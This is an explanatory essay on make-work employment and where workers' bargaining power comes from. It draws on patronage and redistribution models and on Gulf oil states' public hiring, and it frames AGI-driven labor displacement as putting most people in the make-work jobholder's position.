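# Make-work employment as a stabilizer when human labor is economically unnecessary

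## What make-work is and how being needed gives workers power

Make-work is paid employment whose output is worth less to the payer than the wage, but which the payer keeps for another purpose. The payer may be a government, a state-owned firm or a private employer. Payers often use these jobs to buy loyalty. Rulers have also funded them because they worried about what large numbers of idle people might do, and some unions have been strong enough to make employers keep jobs after a new machine had taken over the work.

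Workers have usually won concessions by threatening to stop doing work that somebody needed. Nobody needs the work done in a make-work job, so people in these jobs must find another threat or depend on the goodwill of whoever pays them.

Most of the evidence comes from four cases. The Gulf oil monarchies employ a large share of their working citizens in government jobs and pay them from oil income. The Soviet Union guaranteed employment, and its factories kept more workers than they needed because the state covered their losses. For decades, union contracts and state laws required American railroads and other employers to pay for labor they did not need, a practice critics called featherbedding. The fourth case is public works, which are temporary government jobs meant to relieve unemployment. One American program of the 1930s, the Civil Works Administration, employed more than four million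 people at its peak.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all economically useful human work, would put most people in the position of these jobholders. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, the philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri traces workers' past gains to their power to stop production, elites' fear of revolution, and full employment. He argues that replacing workers with AI weakens that power just when they need it to win new institutions. This worry is close to what others call gradual disempowerment.

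### What counts as make-work

Critics of make-work tend to use only the first half of the definition. The free-market blog Cafe Hayek (2009), for instance, objects that people in such jobs produce less value than they receive in pay. This is also true of many jobs that lose money by accident. A restaurant owner who overestimates demand may employ waiters whose work brings in less than their wages. If the owner notices and still keeps one because he is a nephew, that job is make-work. A factory manager who keeps idle machinists through a slump because he expects orders to return in spring falls between these two cases. Economists call this labor hoarding, and it becomes more like make-work the longer the orders fail to arrive.

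Useful public employment differs from make-work. A nurse in a public hospital sells nothing, but the government that pays the nurse wants patients treated, and the treatment may be worth far more to it than the wage. The distinction depends on how much the output is worth to the payer, whether or not any customer pays for it. That worth is hard to measure, and national accounts do not help much. Statisticians value most government output at what it cost to produce, so a ministry with idle clerks adds to measured output just as a busy one does.

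Public works programs can be hard to classify as either make-work or useful work. The World Bank describes them as temporary, low-skill jobs at wages that officials set, often below the market rate, with income support as their main function. The work serves partly to screen applicants, since a government that cannot observe household incomes can assume that people with better options will not volunteer for hard labor at low pay. A road built this way may be worth the labor that went into it. If it is not, and the program continues because the work screens applicants, the jobs are make-work, even though they serve a sensible purpose.

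Unlike make-work, badly paid useful work is worth more to the employer than it pays. A nanny may earn 60 a day for work worth 150 to the family, because plenty of other people would take the job. The sociologist Frances Fox Piven pointed out in an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, that if maids and nannies stop working, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may be unable to get to work either. Low pay is therefore poor evidence that nobody needs the work. The debate over "bullshit jobs", the anthropologist David Graeber's name for jobs that their own holders believe to be pointless, does not settle whether work is needed either, since a lawyer may feel that way about work that earns the firm three times the lawyer's salary.

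People have also long argued about whether make-work gives workers dignity. In a parable popular with economists, a visitor asks why a crew is digging with shovels when machines are available, hears that the aim is to create jobs, and suggests giving the men spoons. A commentary in The Japan Times (2016) complained that people who enjoy the story miss how much work matters to human dignity. The economists' reply is that workers will know nobody needed the digging. Both sides are arguing about what a job does for the person in it, which is separate from the power it gives them, because someone can be proud of a job and still get nothing by threatening to leave it.

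### Where workers' power comes from

Leverage is the ability to make someone worse off for refusing your demand. The usual account of where workers get it starts with the sociologists Wright and Silver. *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) separated structural power, which workers have simply through their place in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by organizing. *Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003) built on that division and named the two kinds of structural power.

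"Marketplace bargaining power" comes from scarcity. Workers have it when their skills are rare, when unemployment is low, or when they can live without wages and so can refuse a job. "Workplace bargaining power" comes from workers' position in production. Where many steps depend on each other, a small stoppage can spread. A handful of people on one stretch of an assembly line can halt the plant, and a rail strike can halt a company that keeps no stock of parts. Both kinds of power depend on somebody wanting the output, so a translator of a rare language has no marketplace power in an office that never receives letters in that language.

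States have also needed workers, as soldiers as well as producers. Silver argues that workers' bargaining power against their own governments grew with the great-power rivalries of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when armies and munitions plants needed huge numbers of them. She also argues that governments expanded workers' rights to keep them loyal.

Wright matched each form of worker organization to an arena, with unions bargaining in the labor market, works councils inside the firm, and parties in the state. Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018), in *The Power Resources Approach*, agree that organization can partly make up for missing structural power. They also add legal rights, which they call institutional power. A right to bargain, or a rule against dismissal, still protects workers after their other strengths have faded. This matters for make-work because a contract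 that workers won when the employer needed them can outlast the need. Schmalz and colleagues note that many studies in this literature came out of close collaboration between scholars and unionists looking for ways to revive unions. The literature is therefore more useful as a catalog of what workers have tried than as a measure of how often each approach works.

Votes do not depend on usefulness at all. Politicians need majorities, and an idle clerk's vote counts as much as a surgeon's.

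The remaining kind, disruptive power, includes strikes as Schmalz and colleagues use the term. For make-work, it is more useful to limit the term to the leverage people get from blocking roads or sites or disrupting public order, which they can have even if nobody wants their labor. Schmalz and colleagues give the example of Uganda's self-employed minibus and motorcycle-taxi drivers, who organized despite having no employer to strike against and little influence on policy. Piven gave a clearer example in her presidential address, published in the American Sociological Association's *American Sociological Review* (2008). Unemployed workers in Argentina, with no work to withdraw, blockaded roads and forced the government to introduce what she describes as the first unemployment subsidies in Latin America.

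Piven takes this idea further than the evidence quite supports. In her theory, everyone who takes part in social cooperation has potential power over those who rely on it. Even idle people have it, because others depend on them to respect the norms of civic life. But if everybody has this power, it cannot explain why some groups win and most do not. Piven grants that the power usually goes unused. To use it, people have to see that they have it, break rules, act together, and get by while the cooperation they also depend on is interrupted. They also risk being shot by the authorities. She describes farmers near Calcutta who refused to give up land for a chemical plant and got the plan shelved, at least for a time, after fourteen of them had died.

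Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between exit, which means leaving a bad arrangement, and voice, which means pressing for change from within. Threatening to quit gives people in make-work jobs no leverage, because the payer doesn't need their work. They have to rely on voice, through accepted channels such as a vote, a union or a petition, or through disruption that might make the payer listen.

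### What the payer gains and loses

A little arithmetic shows why exit is empty. The numbers are invented and serve only as illustration. Let *w* be a worker's daily wage and *v* the value of a day's output to the payer. When the worker strikes, the payer loses the output but keeps the wage, so the strike costs the payer *v* − *w* a day. With *w* = 100 and *v* = 150, the payer loses 50 a day and has a reason to settle. With *w* = 100 and *v* = 20, the payer *saves* 80 a day and has a reason to hope that the strike goes on. (If a law or contract obliges the payer to keep paying strikers, the second strike costs the payer 20, which is still not much of a threat.)

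The gap *w* − *v* is the subsidy, 80 in this example. A payer who bears it must be getting something else in return, and three other options limit how much that something can be worth. The payer could end the job and put up with the consequences, whose expected cost is their likelihood times the damage: a one-in-ten chance of riots or lost support worth 900 counts as 90. Or the payer could end the job and suppress any unrest by force. Or the payer could calm people in some cheaper way, such as a cash grant. The job survives only while it costs no more than the cheapest of these:

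*w* − *v* ≤ the smallest of (expected cost of the unrest or lost support averted, cost of suppression, cost of calming people another way)

The table applies this ceiling to the job with a subsidy of 80. All figures are per jobholder per day.

| Situation | Unrest or lost support | Suppression | Calming people another way | Ceiling | Does the job survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 200 | 100 | 90 | Yes |
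| Force becomes cheap | 90 | 50 | 100 | 50 | No |
| A smaller cash grant would do | 90 | 200 | 60 | 60 | No |
| Jobholders can no longer organize | 30 | 200 | 100 | 30 | No |

At the starting point the jobholders have leverage, because the payer would tolerate a subsidy of up to 90. They could push the wage from 100 to 110 before the payer would be better off dismissing them. But none of that leverage comes from their work, and they control only part of it. When force becomes cheap, the payer dismisses them even though they are as angry, organized and useful as before.

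In the column for calming people another way, replacing the job with a grant equal to the full wage would cost 100, against 80 for the job, because the payer would give up output worth 20. If the job produced nothing, that advantage would disappear, and the job would cost more than the grant once the payer added supervisors and office space. A payer who keeps wholly useless jobs must therefore believe that a job does something the same money would not. One possible explanation, from the commitment theory of patronage jobs, is that the job binds the holder and the patron together because the holder would lose it if the patron went.

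The three costs also affect one another. Piven observes that strikes are far less likely to succeed when elites feel free to call in troops, and that fear of voters who sympathize with the strikers is one thing that restrains elites. The vote therefore matters in two ways, as support the payer might lose and as a deterrent to using force.

Real payers don't follow this pattern exactly. The minister whom workers thank for their jobs is often not the one who has to find the money, and nobody knows how damaging unrest will be until the dismissals have happened. Some governments will keep paying above the ceiling because they fear unrest, and others will cut jobs and face worse unrest than they expected.

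### Marginal and collective need

So far *v* has been the output of one worker, which can badly understate how much the payer needs the workers as a group. A permit office might employ 1,000 clerks when 900 could do all the work. Each earns 100 a day, and the permits are worth 150,000 a day to the government. If one clerk leaves, or even a hundred, nobody outside the office notices. If all 1,000 walk out together, permits stop, and the government loses 150,000 in output while saving 100,000 in wages, a net loss of 50,000 a day. Marginal need, what the payer would lose if one worker left, is therefore zero, even though collective need, what the payer would lose if all of them stopped at once, is large.

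That collective need can protect surplus workers if everyone bargains together. In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) modelled a firm negotiating with two groups of workers who first choose whether to organize jointly or separately. In their model, groups that can replace each other organize jointly, while groups whose work is complementary organize separately. If half the clerks strike alone, the other half can still process the most urgent permits, so neither half has much bargaining power by itself. But a harbor's pilots and crane drivers can each close the port on their own, and each group does better by bargaining separately.

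The government could undermine the surplus clerks' protection by turning the other clerks against them. The hundred surplus clerks cost 10,000 a day, and the government could offer to dismiss them and share the savings among the remaining 900, about 11 a day each. Whether the 900 refuse depends on solidarity, union rules, and whether they suspect they are next. Overstaffing also helps the employer in small disputes, since up to a hundred clerks can strike without any effect. An employer may even hire more people than the work requires so that no single worker gains leverage by threatening to quit.

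An employer can also stop needing its workers as a group. If the government buys software that issues the permits, they will still be issued even if all 1,000 clerks strike. The clerks' remaining power then comes from their votes, whatever their contract still guarantees, and public protest.

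## Why governments hand out jobs instead of cash

Hiring people is an expensive way to make them better off. Suppose a woman earns 60 a year in a private job and a government wants to give her an extra 20. It could send her 20 in cash. If it instead hires her at 80 for an equally tiring job that produces nothing, it spends four times as much for the same gain to her, because it has to replace the 60 she gives up. It also has to pay for a desk, tools and a supervisor, so even if she had been unemployed, the job would cost more than sending her the full wage in cash.

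Governments often choose jobs over cash. Economists have offered several explanations, which lead to quite different conclusions about how much power the jobholder has.

### A promise both sides can believe

Courts will not enforce the sale of a vote, so a voter who takes money before an election can still vote for the other side, and a politician who promises to pay afterwards can keep the money. *The Political Economy of Clientelism* (Robinson and Verdier, 2013) argues that this is why so much redistribution takes the form of public employment. In its model, politicians competing for office make offers, citizens who care about both income and ideology vote, and the winner then decides whether to deliver. An offer is credible only if each side would still want to keep its part of the bargain when the time came.

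For the voter, this requires a rent, meaning income above what she could get elsewhere for the same effort, and she must lose it if her patron, the politician who gave her the job, loses office. A job can meet both conditions because a politician can give it to one person but not her neighbor, and can take it back.

The politician must also still want to employ her after winning, so her work must be worth its cost. Robinson and Verdier point to moral hazard, which arises because an employer cannot watch workers all the time. A worker who could easily find an equally good job has little reason to fear dismissal and may slack off. Paying her more than she could earn elsewhere gives her something to lose. A politician who wants the work done therefore has a reason to keep paying this premium, or rent, after the election.

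An example, again with invented numbers, shows how a job differs from a grant. The election falls between the first and second years. Having the rival in office is worth 15 to the woman. The public job pays 80 a year, 20 more than her private job.

| What the patron offers | Her gain if the patron wins | Her gain if the rival wins | Whom she supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash of 40, paid before the election | 40 | 55 | Rival |
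| Cash of 40, promised for afterwards | 0, because the patron keeps the money | 15 | Rival |
| A job that the rival would take away | 40 | 35 | Patron |
| The same job with tenure | 40 | 55 | Rival |

The advance grant and the revocable job are both worth 40 to her if the patron wins, but only the job gives her a reason to want him to win. (One vote almost never decides an election, so the argument works better for people who also canvass or bring their relatives to the polls.)

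The job also leaves her in a weak bargaining position. She might threaten to back the rival unless the patron raises her pay, but carrying out the threat would leave her 5 worse off, so he can ignore it. He can even ask for unpaid canvassing, as long as she would rather do it than lose 5. A thousand such workers acting together might be able to oust him, but they would lose their jobs if they did. The rival could promise to keep them on, but he has his own supporters to reward.

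Robinson and Verdier find that redistributing through public jobs is more attractive to politicians where productivity is low and inequality is high. In the example, the public wage has to exceed 75 to win the woman's support. If a new factory raised her private pay to 75, the public wage would have to exceed 90. Patrons can therefore lose from private growth. The waste also increases when the stakes of winning office are higher and when voters care more about ideology than money. Public services suffer too, because politicians hire partly to win votes and not only to provide the schooling or road repair that residents want.

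*Politicians, Bureaucrats and Targeted Redistribution* (Enikolopov 2010) offers some support from American local government, where appointed managers used patronage jobs less than elected politicians did. A manager who hopes for a better post elsewhere gains less from employees' gratitude than a mayor who needs votes.

But the theory does not fully explain make-work. If the woman's output is worth 85 to the patron, he gains by keeping her on at 80 after the election. If it is worth only 50, he would save 30 by dismissing her the day after he wins, and she can expect him to do so. Make-work output is always worth less to the patron than the wage, so he needs some further reason to keep his word.

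The next election could give the politician a reason to keep paying her. If her support next time is worth 40 to him, he will accept a loss of 30. But he would also keep paying a cash allowance of 20 that he could stop at any time, and the allowance would be cheaper. The commitment theory is better at explaining why politicians fill useful posts with supporters, and perhaps why they create too many such posts, than why anyone pays people to do nothing.

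### Hiding a transfer from the people who pay for it

Voters who would reject a cash transfer may accept the same money paid as wages for a government job. Alesina, Baqir and Easterly (2000), in *Redistributive Public Employment*, modelled this disguised redistribution and looked for evidence of it in American cities. City governments employed significantly more people where incomes were more unequal and the population was more ethnically fragmented. This is consistent with politicians using jobs to get around opposition to open transfers, although such cities may also need more police officers and social workers.

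In Italy, a government that taxed the richer North to send cheques to the South would meet opposition from northern voters. *Redistribution Through Public Employment* (Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno, 2001) suggests that the government could instead hire new teachers and place most of them in the South. Northerners might accept this because they do not know how many teachers the schools need.

In 1995 the public sector employed about 12 percent of workers in northern Italy and 22 percent in the South. Alesina and colleagues estimated how many public employees the South would have had at northern staffing rates. About 20 percent of southern posts were surplus when staffing was measured against population, and 55 percent when it was measured against regional output. The surplus was roughly 40 percent in estimates that also accounted for income, age structure and urbanization. Public wages were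 almost the same across the country, although living costs and private wages were lower in the South. After adjustment for these differences, the remaining southern public employees were overpaid by some 11 to 18 percent.

If *Q* is the share of posts that are surplus and *P* is the share of pay that is excess, the subsidy as a share of the wage bill is:

*Q* + *P*(1 − *Q*)

The term (1 − *Q*) prevents double counting, because *Q* already includes the whole wage of every surplus worker. With *Q* = 0.40 and *P* = 0.15, the result is 0.49, or about half of the southern public wage bill. The full range is 30 to 65 percent.

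This does not mean that half the staff were idle. The South had far more teachers per resident than the North, but it also had more children, and its primary school classes were slightly larger. The post office looks more like make-work, since a northern postal worker handled about ten times as much mail a year as a southern one. Southerners did not get better services from the extra staff either. They rated their municipal offices 4.6 out of 10, compared with 6.3 in the North.

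Some of the subsidy may also have been unintended. National bargaining between the government and the unions set the same wages everywhere, which was bound to make public jobs more attractive in the cheaper region. Alesina and colleagues reply that nobody tried to vary the wages, which suggests that politicians found the result convenient. *The regional distribution of public employment* takes a kinder view of such hiring, arguing that placing public jobs in low-productivity regions can ease the trade-off between equity and efficiency, presumably because hiring people there reduces private output less.

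If governments create jobs to hide a transfer, a worker's political loyalty matters less than it does in the commitment theory. A postal worker in Naples who votes for the opposition still brings northern money south. Striking is risky, however, because the job is safe only as long as taxpayers do not look closely at it. If the mail were no slower during a strike, northern taxpayers would see that they were paying for unnecessary work.

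Such jobs can also create some of the dependence that makes them valuable. Alesina and colleagues argue that secure, well-paid public posts discouraged southern Italians from looking for private work and made it expensive for private firms to compete for staff. Later Italian evidence in VoxEU's *Local interactions between public and private employment* is consistent with this argument, as areas with larger cuts in public employment seem to have had a relative increase in private jobs.

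### Bargaining with public money

Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, model make-work in its purest form, with surplus employees who produce nothing. A politician and the manager of a firm bargain over how many of these workers the firm will carry and how large a subsidy it will get. The subsidy comes from the treasury, so it costs the politician only the political trouble of obtaining it, which is usually less than the sum itself. The two players' payoffs are:

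Politician: *B*(*L*) − *C*(*T*) + *b*

Manager: *απ* + *T* − *wL* − *b*

Here *L* is the number of surplus workers, *w* their wage, *B* the political benefit of employing them, *T* the net subsidy and *C* its political cost. The manager, who also stands for any private shareholders, owns a share *α* of the firm's profit *π* and may pay the politician a bribe *b*.

Suppose that a surplus worker costs a private firm 100 and brings a politician support worth 70. The politician would not pay for this job himself. But if a subsidy of 110 does him political damage worth only 55, he gains 15 and the firm's manager gains 10. Taxpayers, who have no part in the deal, pay the 110.

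Without bribes, a politician who controls hiring can load workers onto the firm until its profit is gone. A manager who controls hiring can refuse, so the politician has to buy the jobs with subsidies. With bribes, the number of surplus workers is the same whoever controls hiring, because the manager can pay the politician to accept fewer or the politician can pay the manager to take more. The model also implies that selling a state firm can make overstaffing worse if politicians keep control of hiring and cannot take bribes, because they can then use the new owners' profits to pay for the jobs.

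Shleifer and Vishny cite an example of such jobs at a state-owned Italian steel plant near Naples, which never produced anything and only put people on the payroll. In *The Costs of Political Influence*, Olofsgård and Desai use surveys of about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries to argue that politically influential firms make a similar exchange, receiving subsidies and protection but giving up some control.

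The surplus workers take no part in this bargaining. They affect it only through *B*, for instance because the politician wants their union's support or fears they would riot if nobody hired them. The same fear is behind some Chinese hiring in response to unrest. The job also depends on the political cost of the subsidy. If a stricter finance minister raises that cost from 55 to 80, the job disappears, although the worker's support is still worth 70. Shleifer and Vishny assume that politicians benefit from surplus jobs. Their model does not explain why the politician could not give his supporters treasury money directly. The explanation still has to come from concealment, commitment or fear of unrest.

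### Work as a test of need

Jobs can also be cheaper than cash when officials use them, as in public works, to screen out people who are not poor. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 adults are destitute and nobody can tell which ones. Giving everyone 60 would cost 60,000. If all the others already earn more than 60, a job at that wage attracts only the 200. Even with another 20 a head for tools and foremen, it costs 16,000. (Franklin Roosevelt's preference for work over relief cheques had more to do with morale.)

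Pay helps distinguish jobs meant to test need from patronage, because a test of need has to pay badly and patronage has to pay more than the holder could earn elsewhere. In southern Italy, public employees earned about 26 percent more than similar workers in private jobs, so those posts were not a test of need. Among working heads of household in the south, 49 percent of those with a parent who had held a public job also had one, compared with 24 percent of the rest. Family connections may have helped the children of public employees get hired, or they may have grown up wanting the same security.

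Relief workers don't have to please a patron, but they have little bargaining power because officials will conclude that anyone who quits did not need the help.

### When the patron cannot take the job back

In the commitment theory, the patron favors jobs because he can take them away, and the threat of losing the job keeps the holder obedient. Shleifer and Vishny report an extreme case from Greece, where the entire staff of state firms changed when the opposition won an election. Tenure should break this arrangement. In the earlier example, the woman with a tenured job keeps her extra 20 whoever wins, so she supports the rival she already preferred.

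Yet governments hand out many tenured posts. In Italy, strong public-sector unions protected job security, and public employment was slow to fall once it had risen. Such secure jobs are harder to explain by the commitment theory than as a disguised transfer. The theory may still be partly right, because a minister who cannot dismiss a clerk may still control promotions and postings. A patron who expects to lose the next election also has a reason to grant tenure, since it keeps his supporters employed after he leaves office.

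Tenure protects people in make-work jobs but doesn't give them leverage. An idle clerk with tenure can vote against the minister or join a protest and still draw a salary, but a strike wouldn't put pressure on the government, which doesn't need the clerk's work. Tenured officials whose work matters are in a much stronger position, because they can safely object to a policy that the government needs them to carry out.

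Governments can also try to take back tenure, as the United States is now doing with some senior career officials. In February 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that influence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) says people in these posts have different notice and appeal rights from other civil servants when an agency wants to remove them. In the rule, OPM cites the president's conclusion that "policy resistance is a significant problem", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026).

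Opponents are challenging the change in federal court. In Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June after a further executive order, they argue that the change would strip tens of thousands of career posts of protections that Congress required. OPM replies that Congress excluded policy-influencing posts from those protections in 1978. It also says that bans on political discrimination and whistleblower retaliation remain, although the employing agencies will now enforce them instead of the Office of Special Counsel.

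The administration wants to weaken these officials' tenure because their work matters. Someone who drafts regulations, for example, can delay them. An idle clerk in a make-work job cannot obstruct anything, so a government has less reason to attack the clerk's tenure, except to save the wage.

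## Government jobs for citizens in the Gulf oil states

Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council, have for decades passed on much of their oil income to citizens as secure government jobs. When money has run short, they have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff.

### From the oil sale to the salary

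In Kuwait, a state company sells crude oil abroad, the proceeds go to the treasury, and ministries pay their staff from the budget. A sovereign wealth fund invests the surpluses from good years. The International Monetary Fund's regular review, *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), estimates that oil and investments brought the government about 71 percent of GDP in 2025. All other revenue, including taxes and fees, came to less than 7 percent of GDP. The fund held assets worth 640 percent of GDP, or about a trillion dollars.

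Migrants do most of the work in private firms. Hertog (2014), in *Arab Gulf States*, traces this to the oil booms after the Second World War, when Gulf economies needed far more labor than their small populations could supply. From the 1960s, governments tied foreign workers to local sponsors, usually their employers. Most of these workers still needed their sponsor's consent to change jobs when Hertog wrote. Oil income paid for government jobs that gave citizens convenient working conditions and higher pay than private firms offered. Private employers came to prefer foreigners, who were cheaper and easier to control. In Oman, citizens hold 12.5 percent of private-sector jobs, according to Ennis in *Millennial Dreams in Oil Economies*.

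The migrants' position shows that workers can be needed and still have little power. Building sites, shops and many households would stop if migrants all stopped working at once, but a migrant who falls out with a sponsor risks losing the right to stay, and few can join a union. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf states repression of migrant workers during conflict* (2026) describes how informal networks and diaspora groups tried to make up for the lack of unions during the 2026 war with Iran, mainly by sharing information and giving humanitarian help. Citizens do less of the work that keeps the economy running, but rulers cannot easily deport them and have more reason to fear their anger.

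Scholars call a country financed in this way a rentier state, because it lives mainly on income from outside its citizens' work and has little need to tax them. Hertog (2010), in *The sociology of the Gulf rentier systems*, lists Hossein Mahdavy (1970), Hazem Beblawi (1987) and Giacomo Luciani (1987) among the theory's early authors. In Beblawi's definition, as Daoud, in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, summarizes it, rent comes from abroad, takes little work to earn and goes mainly to the government. Luciani and others connected such income with a lack of democracy, since rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes have less reason to give them a say. Taxes in the Gulf bring in under 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies. (Some writers expect income from AI to have a similar effect.)

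If the theory is right, Gulf civil servants in make-work jobs cannot put much pressure on the state by refusing to work or pay tax, as people elsewhere have done. The theory's claim that their salaries buy obedience is weaker. Moritz disputes it in *Reformers and the Rentier State*, drawing on 135 interviews with citizens of Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, where opposition continued after 2011 despite the money.

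### How many citizens the state employs

In most countries about 20 percent of nationals have a public-sector job, according to Hertog's 2014 study. In every Gulf state except Bahrain, more citizens worked for the government than for private firms.

Newer figures are patchy. The IMF gives a recent share for Kuwait, but the shares for Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE come from Al-Atiqi's *Laboring Against Themselves* (2013). The pay comparisons also draw on Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models* and Economy Middle East's *Can GCC redefine its social contracts for a sustainable future*.

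| State | Employed citizens who work for the government | Public pay |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | About 80% (IMF, 2026) | 40–60% above comparable private jobs |
| Qatar | 92% (Al-Atiqi, 2013) | 60% raise in 2011 |
| UAE | 90% (Al-Atiqi, 2013) | Raises of 35–45% announced in 2011 |
| Saudi Arabia | About 80% (Al-Atiqi, 2013) | Average above 13,000 riyals a month in 2023, when over half of Saudis in private jobs earned under 5,000 (Economy Middle East) |
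| Oman | More than half (Hertog, data for 2011) | Average 97% above private pay (Noria Research) |
| Bahrain | Less than half (Hertog, data for 2013) | Average 15% above private pay (Noria Research) |

The Saudi share is either out of date or was always too high. In 2023 about 2.3 million Saudis had private-sector jobs. If they made up only 20 percent of employed citizens, 11.5 million Saudis would have been working. The country has about 19 million citizens, according to the Economic Research Forum, and more than half of Saudis are under 25.

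Kuwait spends a larger share of GDP on government pay than any of its neighbors. Its public wage bill, including allowances, was over 31 percent of GDP in the 2024/25 budget year. The IMF calculates that it could reach 45 percent by 2050 if hiring continues at the current pace. Saudi Arabia is already reining in its wage bill, and Kuwait and Oman need to do so, according to the IMF's *Enhancing Resilience to Global Shocks* (2025).

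Part of Kuwait's public wage bill is a subsidy even if every post is useful. Public jobs pay 40 to 60 percent more than private ones, so 29 to 38 percent of a public salary is excess. If that held across the whole payroll, the excess would cost roughly 9 to 12 percent of GDP. Wages for unnecessary posts would add to that.

Nobody has a good count of the unnecessary posts. In 2016 the Saudi civil service minister, Khaled al-Araj, said on television that government employees did no more than an hour of real work a day. He was defending cuts to their bonuses, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Al-Bab's *Can the private sector save Gulf monarchies?* (2013) quotes Hertog as writing that "politically determined over-employment is rampant" in the Gulf public sector. Kuwait also gets poor results for its money, ranking behind its neighbors on education and government effectiveness. But public payrolls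 in the Gulf include nurses, teachers and police officers as well as idle clerks.

These jobs look like a share of the oil income that citizens have come to regard as theirs. The commitment theory of patronage does not fit them well, because Gulf rulers do not stand for election and, as Al-Atiqi notes, rarely lay citizens off.

### What protesters obtained in 2011 and 2021

In early 2011, uprisings overthrew the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, and the Gulf governments hurried to prevent similar unrest at home. In February and March, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia issued decrees worth an estimated $130 billion, about 30 percent of the country's annual GDP. According to Al-Atiqi, they included a 15 percent raise for government employees, a bonus of two months' salary, aid for the unemployed and more than 60,000 new law-enforcement jobs at the interior ministry.

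The police jobs gave an income to young men who might have protested, and gave the government more people to control protests. This would make it easier for the state to suppress the next group of unemployed Saudis.

Between February and May 2011, people in the Omani cities of Muscat, Salalah, Sur and especially the industrial port of Sohar protested to demand jobs, unemployment benefits and a higher minimum wage. Ennis describes the protests as among the largest in the country since the Dhofar war ended in 1976. In response, the government announced 35,000 new government jobs according to Hertog, or 50,000 according to Al-Atiqi. It also raised the minimum wage for citizens from 120 to 200 rials a month and created an unemployment benefit of 150 rials.

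It is unclear how many of the promised jobs the government delivered, but this concession to the unemployed disrupted the private sector by persuading other people to quit jobs that employers wanted filled. About 37,000 Omanis reportedly resigned from private firms to apply for the new posts. According to press reports, more than 60,000 quit after the government announced the unemployment benefit, which is plausible because about half of Omanis in private jobs had been earning less than 150 rials. Private employment of Omanis had more than doubled between 2003 and 2010, but then it stopped growing.

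The emir of Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, in January 2011. Thousands of public employees went on strike anyway. The government raised oil-sector salaries by up to 66 percent that September, and customs officers and airline staff then struck for raises too. By March 2012 it had granted a 25 percent increase across the public sector. The finance minister warned that wages had risen to 85 percent of oil revenue. Unlike the emir's one-time gift, the raises cost the government money every year, long after the fear of revolution had passed.

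Fear was probably not the only motive. Qatar had no protests, yet it gave citizens in public jobs a 60 percent raise. Oil averaged over $100 a barrel that year, so the governments could afford the raises. Bahrain's king also offered raises and allowances, but these did not end the protests, because many protesters had political and sectarian grievances. The government put the uprising down by force with Saudi troops in the country. It then launched a wave of repression against the national union federation, according to the ITUC's *Gulf countries and forced labour*.

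Omanis continued to press for jobs after the oil price fell. Between 2017 and 2021 they spread hashtags such as "Omanis without jobs" and "My lord, jobs are our demand". Protests resumed in Sohar in May 2021, during austerity. Within days Sultan Haitham ordered a plan for up to 32,000 jobs, about 12,000 of them in civil and military institutions. Much of the rest was part-time work and subsidized hiring by private firms. It is again unclear how many of the jobs materialized, but the offer was less generous than in 2011, when the government promised at least 35,000 government posts. Responsible Statecraft's *An economic transition fraught with danger for the petro-States of the Gulf* (2021) quotes a young graduate who had given up and was leaving for a job in another Gulf country, which would leave the government with one less jobseeker and put no pressure on it.

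### Kuwait's oil workers

Oil workers are also public employees, but the state depends on what they produce, so a strike by them costs it far more than a strike by surplus clerks could. In April 2016, thousands of oil workers in Kuwait went on strike over a plan to change public-sector pay. On the first day, the country's output fell from about 2.8 million barrels a day to 1.1 million. At that spring's prices, the missing oil was worth some $60 million to $70 million a day.

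Even so, the union called off the strike after three days without a public concession from the government, saying it was acting out of respect for the emir. The government had refused to negotiate under pressure and had brought in other staff to restart part of production. It could also supply customers from storage, so the strikers would have had to hold out until the tanks ran low. The loss was also smaller than it looked, because the country could pump and sell the oil later.

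Oil workers were still in a much better position than clerks. Their raise in September 2011 encouraged other unions to strike for more pay. So clerks may gain from the leverage of colleagues whose work matters, as long as they share an employer and the government wants to avoid treating them too differently. The reform that set off the 2016 strike would have weakened or strengthened this arrangement, depending on whether the government could bring oil workers onto the common pay scale.

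### The young people left out

Hertog (2025) argues in *When rentier patronage breaks down* that government jobs, the main form of patronage in the Gulf, are becoming unavailable to young citizens because budgets have not kept up with population growth. He calls those left out "outsiders" and treats them as a new social class. They have the same citizenship as the insiders in government jobs but must compete with low-paid migrants for private-sector work.

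An example with invented numbers shows why limits on government hiring hurt the young. Suppose a state can afford 100,000 posts and people stay in them for 25 years, so about 4,000 retire each year. As long as 4,000 young people start looking for work each year, everyone gets a post. If that number rises to 10,000, 6,000 a year go without a post, and after ten years there are 60,000 people without one. The government could cut salaries by 20 percent and use the savings to create 25,000 more posts, but that would anger 100,000 people who already work together and can organize. A hiring freeze instead hurts people who are not yet on any payroll. The IMF recommends a version of this freeze for Kuwait that would cap recruitment at the number of retirements.

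The exclusion has gone furthest in the states with less oil income per citizen. Hertog (2023) explains in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf* that young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have lost the de facto guarantee of a government job that their parents had. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE can still afford to hire, though he expects them to face similar trouble in the long run. Hertog's account fits the figures Ennis takes from Oman's 2020 census, in which more than half of Omani jobseekers, and 67 percent of those looking for a first job, needed three years or longer to find work. Even in Kuwait, citizens filled more new jobs in the private sector than in government in 2024, for the first time in a decade.

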